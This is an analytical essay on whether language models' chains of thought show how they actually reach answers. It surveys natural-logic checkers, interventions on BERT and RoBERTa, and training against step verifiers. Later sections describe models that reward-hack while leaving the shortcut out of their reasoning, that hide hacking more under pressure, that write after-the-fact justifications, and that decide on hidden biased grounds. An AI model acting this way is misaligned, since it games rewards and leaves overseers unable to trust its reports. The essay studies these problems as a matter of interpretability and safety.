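Suppose a model is given a text in which every bird in the sanctuary was tagged and Hoot is an owl there, and is asked whether Hoot was tagged. By accident, the prompt also includes the answer key, with "yes" next to this question. The model might copy the answer and then write "Every bird in the sanctuary was tagged, and Hoot is an owl in the sanctuary, so Hoot was tagged". The step is valid, given that owls are birds, and both premises are in the text, but the answer did not depend on it. If we changed the key to "no", left the text alone, and the model then answered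 "no", we would know it was following the key.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The step is valid | Prove the conclusion from the premises |
| The answer depends on the step | Change the step, or something else that may have influenced the answer, and see whether the answer changes |
| The network computed something like the step | Change the network's internal states and see whether its output changes as the inference predicts |

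The second claim can also hold without the third. BERT seemed to have learned to treat a shorter sentence as following from a longer one. A model with this habit could write "Some owl was tagged yesterday, so some owl was tagged" and base its answer on that conclusion. The step is valid and the answer depends on it, but the same habit would also produce the invalid step "No owl was tagged yesterday, so no owl was tagged".

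The proof that a checker finds also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. "Stimpy is a cat, so Stimpy is not a poodle" has at least two natural-logic proofs, which make the edits in different orders. A network that did reason by such edits might use either order, or one that the checker never tried. Even a proof by ProoFVer, which is faithful by construction, leaves open how the model reached its answer.

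### Testing which features affect the answer

Most tests of the third claim use small networks trained for NLI, and test them on inferences that replace a single word or phrase. The simplest approach changes the input. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) tests eight BERT-family models on problems built from MED. Each problem puts two related terms in turn into the same sentence, so the right answer depends only on the relation between the terms and the direction of the sentence.

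In one experiment, the sentence stayed the same while the pair of terms changed. A model that uses the lexical relation should change its answer exactly when the new pair changes the correct answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, changed its answer in 61% of the cases where it should have and in 34% of those where it shouldn't have. After extra training on HELP, the monotonicity problems that Yanaka and colleagues generated, these figures were 75% and 28%.

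In another experiment, they kept the terms and changed the sentence around them. Without the HELP training, RoBERTa changed its answer about as often when the new sentence had the same direction as when it had the opposite one. It therefore treated *can't live without* and *all* much alike, although the first allows the term that follows to be replaced by a broader one (upward) and the second by a narrower one (downward). An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), suggests that such models accept any replacement by a broader term, whatever the sentence. Training on HELP made RoBERTa much more sensitive to the sentence, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 94% to 67%.

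These experiments show which parts of the input affect the answer but cannot show how, because two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently.

### Swapping a network's internal states

Geiger, Richardson and Potts examined BERT's internal workings in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They wrote MoNLI, a set of 2,678 problems that each replace one noun with a broader or narrower one. In 1,202 of them, the noun falls under "not". After training on ordinary NLI data, BERT got 94.4% of the problems without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on some of the negated problems, it got 90% right on others whose word pairs it had not seen under negation.

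A short algorithm solves every problem in the set:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns.
2. If "not" applies to them, reverse the relation.
3. Return the result.

If BERT had learned this algorithm, it would have to store the relation somewhere and use it later. Geiger and colleagues first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal states. The probes could predict the relation at almost every location tested. But a network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers then used a method they call an interchange intervention. They ran BERT on one problem, replaced its internal state at one location with the state from a different problem, and let the computation continue.

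The inference "This is not a tree, so this is not an elm" is valid. If that location stores the relation between the two nouns, copying in the state from a problem that goes from "pug" to "dog" should make BERT continue as though the second noun were broader than the first. Going from a narrower noun to a broader one is invalid under "not", so the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

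Geiger and colleagues made about seven million swaps, covering every pair of problems, at one promising location in the third of BERT's twelve layers. They then searched for groups of problems in which every swap had the predicted effect, and they report four, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 problems. If swaps had changed the answers at random, even one group larger than 20 would have been extremely unlikely.

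So BERT appears to use the relation in the way the algorithm requires, at least for some words. The largest group makes up less than 4% of MoNLI and contains only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns. BERT may also use the relation this way on the remaining problems, since it might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and the full set of swaps covered only one place.

Another way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to erase it rather than swap it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) removed from a network's final internal state everything that a simple probe could use to read the direction of the sentence. The version of RoBERTa trained on HELP was 79.8% accurate before the removal and 79.7% after. Removing the lexical relation made no difference either, so the network appeared to use neither.

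But when Rozanova and colleagues removed the entailment label, which is the answer itself, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A network cannot give the right answer without representing it somehow, so the method must have left most of the information in place. They think it removes too few of the state's many dimensions to have an effect. Their result is weak evidence about monotonicity, and a reason to distrust any claim that a model ignores a feature if the claim is based on erasing the feature and seeing no change.

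### Negation in larger models

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied two general language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without training them further. Each prompt contained one or three statements and a claim, such as the statement "Ann did not visit Rome" and the claim "Ann visited Rome". The model had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

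Their hypothesis is that the model combines two pieces of information. Let m be 1 if a statement and the claim describe the same event, and 0 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The result for each statement is then

r = m · p(statement) · p(claim)

A result of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "cannot be determined". For the two sentences about Rome, r = 1 · (−1) · (+1) = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim is about Oslo instead, m is 0, so r is 0 with or without the negation.

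To test this, Doan and colleagues searched each model's internal states for a small set of dimensions that carries each variable, and replaced only those dimensions with values from another prompt. When they replaced the dimensions that carry the product of the two polarities, the model gave the predicted answer in 99.3% to 99.9% of cases, as long as the events matched in both prompts or in neither. They had found the dimensions using "did not", but the same dimensions worked almost as well for "never" and "failed to".

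The result was different when the new values came from a prompt whose events did not match. If the product was the same in both prompts, the swap should have left the answer unchanged, but the answer stayed the same in at most 13.5% of cases. The dimensions may therefore encode something closer to "about to answer true" than a general comparison of polarities. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two with their tests when the events match.

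The hypothesis also covers much less than natural logic. It has no rule for replacing a word with a broader one, and none for quantifiers. Given the premise "No one visited Rome" and the claim "John visited Rome", it predicts "cannot be determined" because the subjects differ, but the premise makes the claim false.

A bigger limitation of all these experiments is that none of the models wrote out a chain of thought. Qwen and Phi answered with a single letter. The results suggest that networks can compute with relations like those of natural logic in simple cases, which makes the third claim plausible for a short step. Testing it for a written step would require swapping the relation while the model is writing and checking whether both the written conclusion and the final answer change.

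### How often the reasoning leaves something out

For the second claim, the relevant measurement is how often something influences an answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives one such figure for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. At the start of a small training run, the model's chain of thought did not mention the shortcut in 11.2% of the cases where it took one.

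That is about one in nine, from one model and one kind of influence. The rate could be quite different for an answer key left in a prompt, which can influence a model strongly. When Yeadon and colleagues tested models on judging a physics solution, the models changed their judgement to fit the answer labelled correct.

Wrong steps also provide indirect evidence. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, translated chains of thought into formal statements and checked them. The check disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with a right answer and 52.4% in chains with a wrong one. If that many steps in successful chains were false, many of the right answers can't have depended on them. But some of these failures are probably translation errors, so the true share of false steps may be much lower.

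A tidy chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model works if the model is good at controlling what it writes there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. A high score doesn't show that a model misleads its readers.

### Rewarding a model for steps that pass

A checker that can tell good steps from bad ones could also be used to train models. Feng and colleagues tried this with VeriCoT, a checker they built that translates steps into first-order logic. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using either a random selection or only chains that had passed the check. They then added preference training, which used pairs of chains to teach the model to favour the one that passed.

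| Training | BioASQ: chains that passed | BioASQ: right answers | ProofWriter: chains that passed | ProofWriter: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Chains that passed | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| The same, with preference training | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Selecting training examples with VeriCoT's checker improved the model's answers, most clearly on ProofWriter. Training the model to prefer chains that passed the check mainly raised the pass rate, by about four points on each of two datasets, while accuracy fell slightly on one and rose slightly on the other. The model may have learned to reason more explicitly, or just to write in a way that VeriCoT can translate.

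Cao and colleagues report larger gains from a different method. Their model writes a formal version of a step, runs it, and reads the result before continuing. After training on examples of this, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for one trained on the same problems without the formal checks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, then raised the average to 51.9%. It also raised the average of a model twice the size from 55.7% to 58.6%.

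These gains don't show that rewarding valid steps works, because the reward formula scores only the final answer and the format, including how often the model calls the checker. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, from teaching the model to use the checker, which can also do calculations.

An early version of Cao and colleagues' training data required an explicit verdict, such as "proved", after each part of the reasoning. Models trained on it stopped doing sums directly and instead wrote down an equation and had the solver confirm it. Their mathematics got considerably worse. The researchers then dropped the requirement.

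Google found more worrying evidence when it analysed its training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of its shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

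If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100, but only 80 of the 126. Someone who relied on the chain of thought would have seen a modest improvement even though the problem had got worse.

A reward for valid steps would also put pressure on the written reasoning, but it wouldn't single out admissions of a shortcut. If a model reaches its answer by deduction, the reward encourages it to write that deduction down. But if the answer came from somewhere else, the reward would favour a less honest account. For example, "Maybe the answer is 14, as in a problem I have seen" honestly describes a guess but is not a valid step, while a derivation of 14 that the model composes afterwards would pass. We can't estimate the strength of this effect from Google's figures, because they come from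 one small run and concern reward hacking, not validity.

Training a model on a checker's verdicts also makes the checker less reliable. A rare mistake, such as VANESSA's acceptance of the "Not applicable" step, hardly affects precision at first, but a model rewarded for every accepted step could learn to write mostly steps of that kind. The checker's precision therefore has to be measured again after training, on steps from the trained model. Even a perfect checker would accept a step that merely repeats its premise, so the model could learn to write those steps too.

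It seems safer to reward only the final answer and let the model use the checker as a tool. If a reward for validity is needed, it should apply only to the final argument, not to the free thinking before it. Even then, the reward could also change the free thinking, because the same network produces both.

### When the argument is enough

One can reply that it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer, because a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion. Mathematicians accept a proof without asking how its author found it.

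The reply is right when the reader wants to know only whether this conclusion is true, a reliable checker has accepted every step the conclusion depends on, and the premises are true as they stand, with no exception elsewhere in the text. The last condition fails if, for example, a benefits rule says that residents over 65 qualify but a later paragraph excludes people who own a second home. A model that approved Ann for some other reason could quote the first rule and leave out the second. A checker that treats the quoted rule as a premise would then accept the step as both valid and grounded.

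The reply fails when the question is about the model. In the example with the answer key, the valid step gives no reason to expect the model to answer the next question correctly, which may have no key. Testing the model on similar questions without a key would be a far more informative way to predict its accuracy there than checking its steps.

A valid step may also fail to show how the model reached its answer when the premises permit a decision without requiring it. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to refuse any applicant who has missed a payment. A model refuses Ben's application and writes, "Ben missed a payment, so the bank may refuse him." The step is valid and its premises are true. But if the model approves other applicants with the same record and refuses Ben because of his surname, the step justifies the refusal without explaining why the model made it. Checking the step could not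 reveal the role of the surname, but resubmitting the application under another name might.
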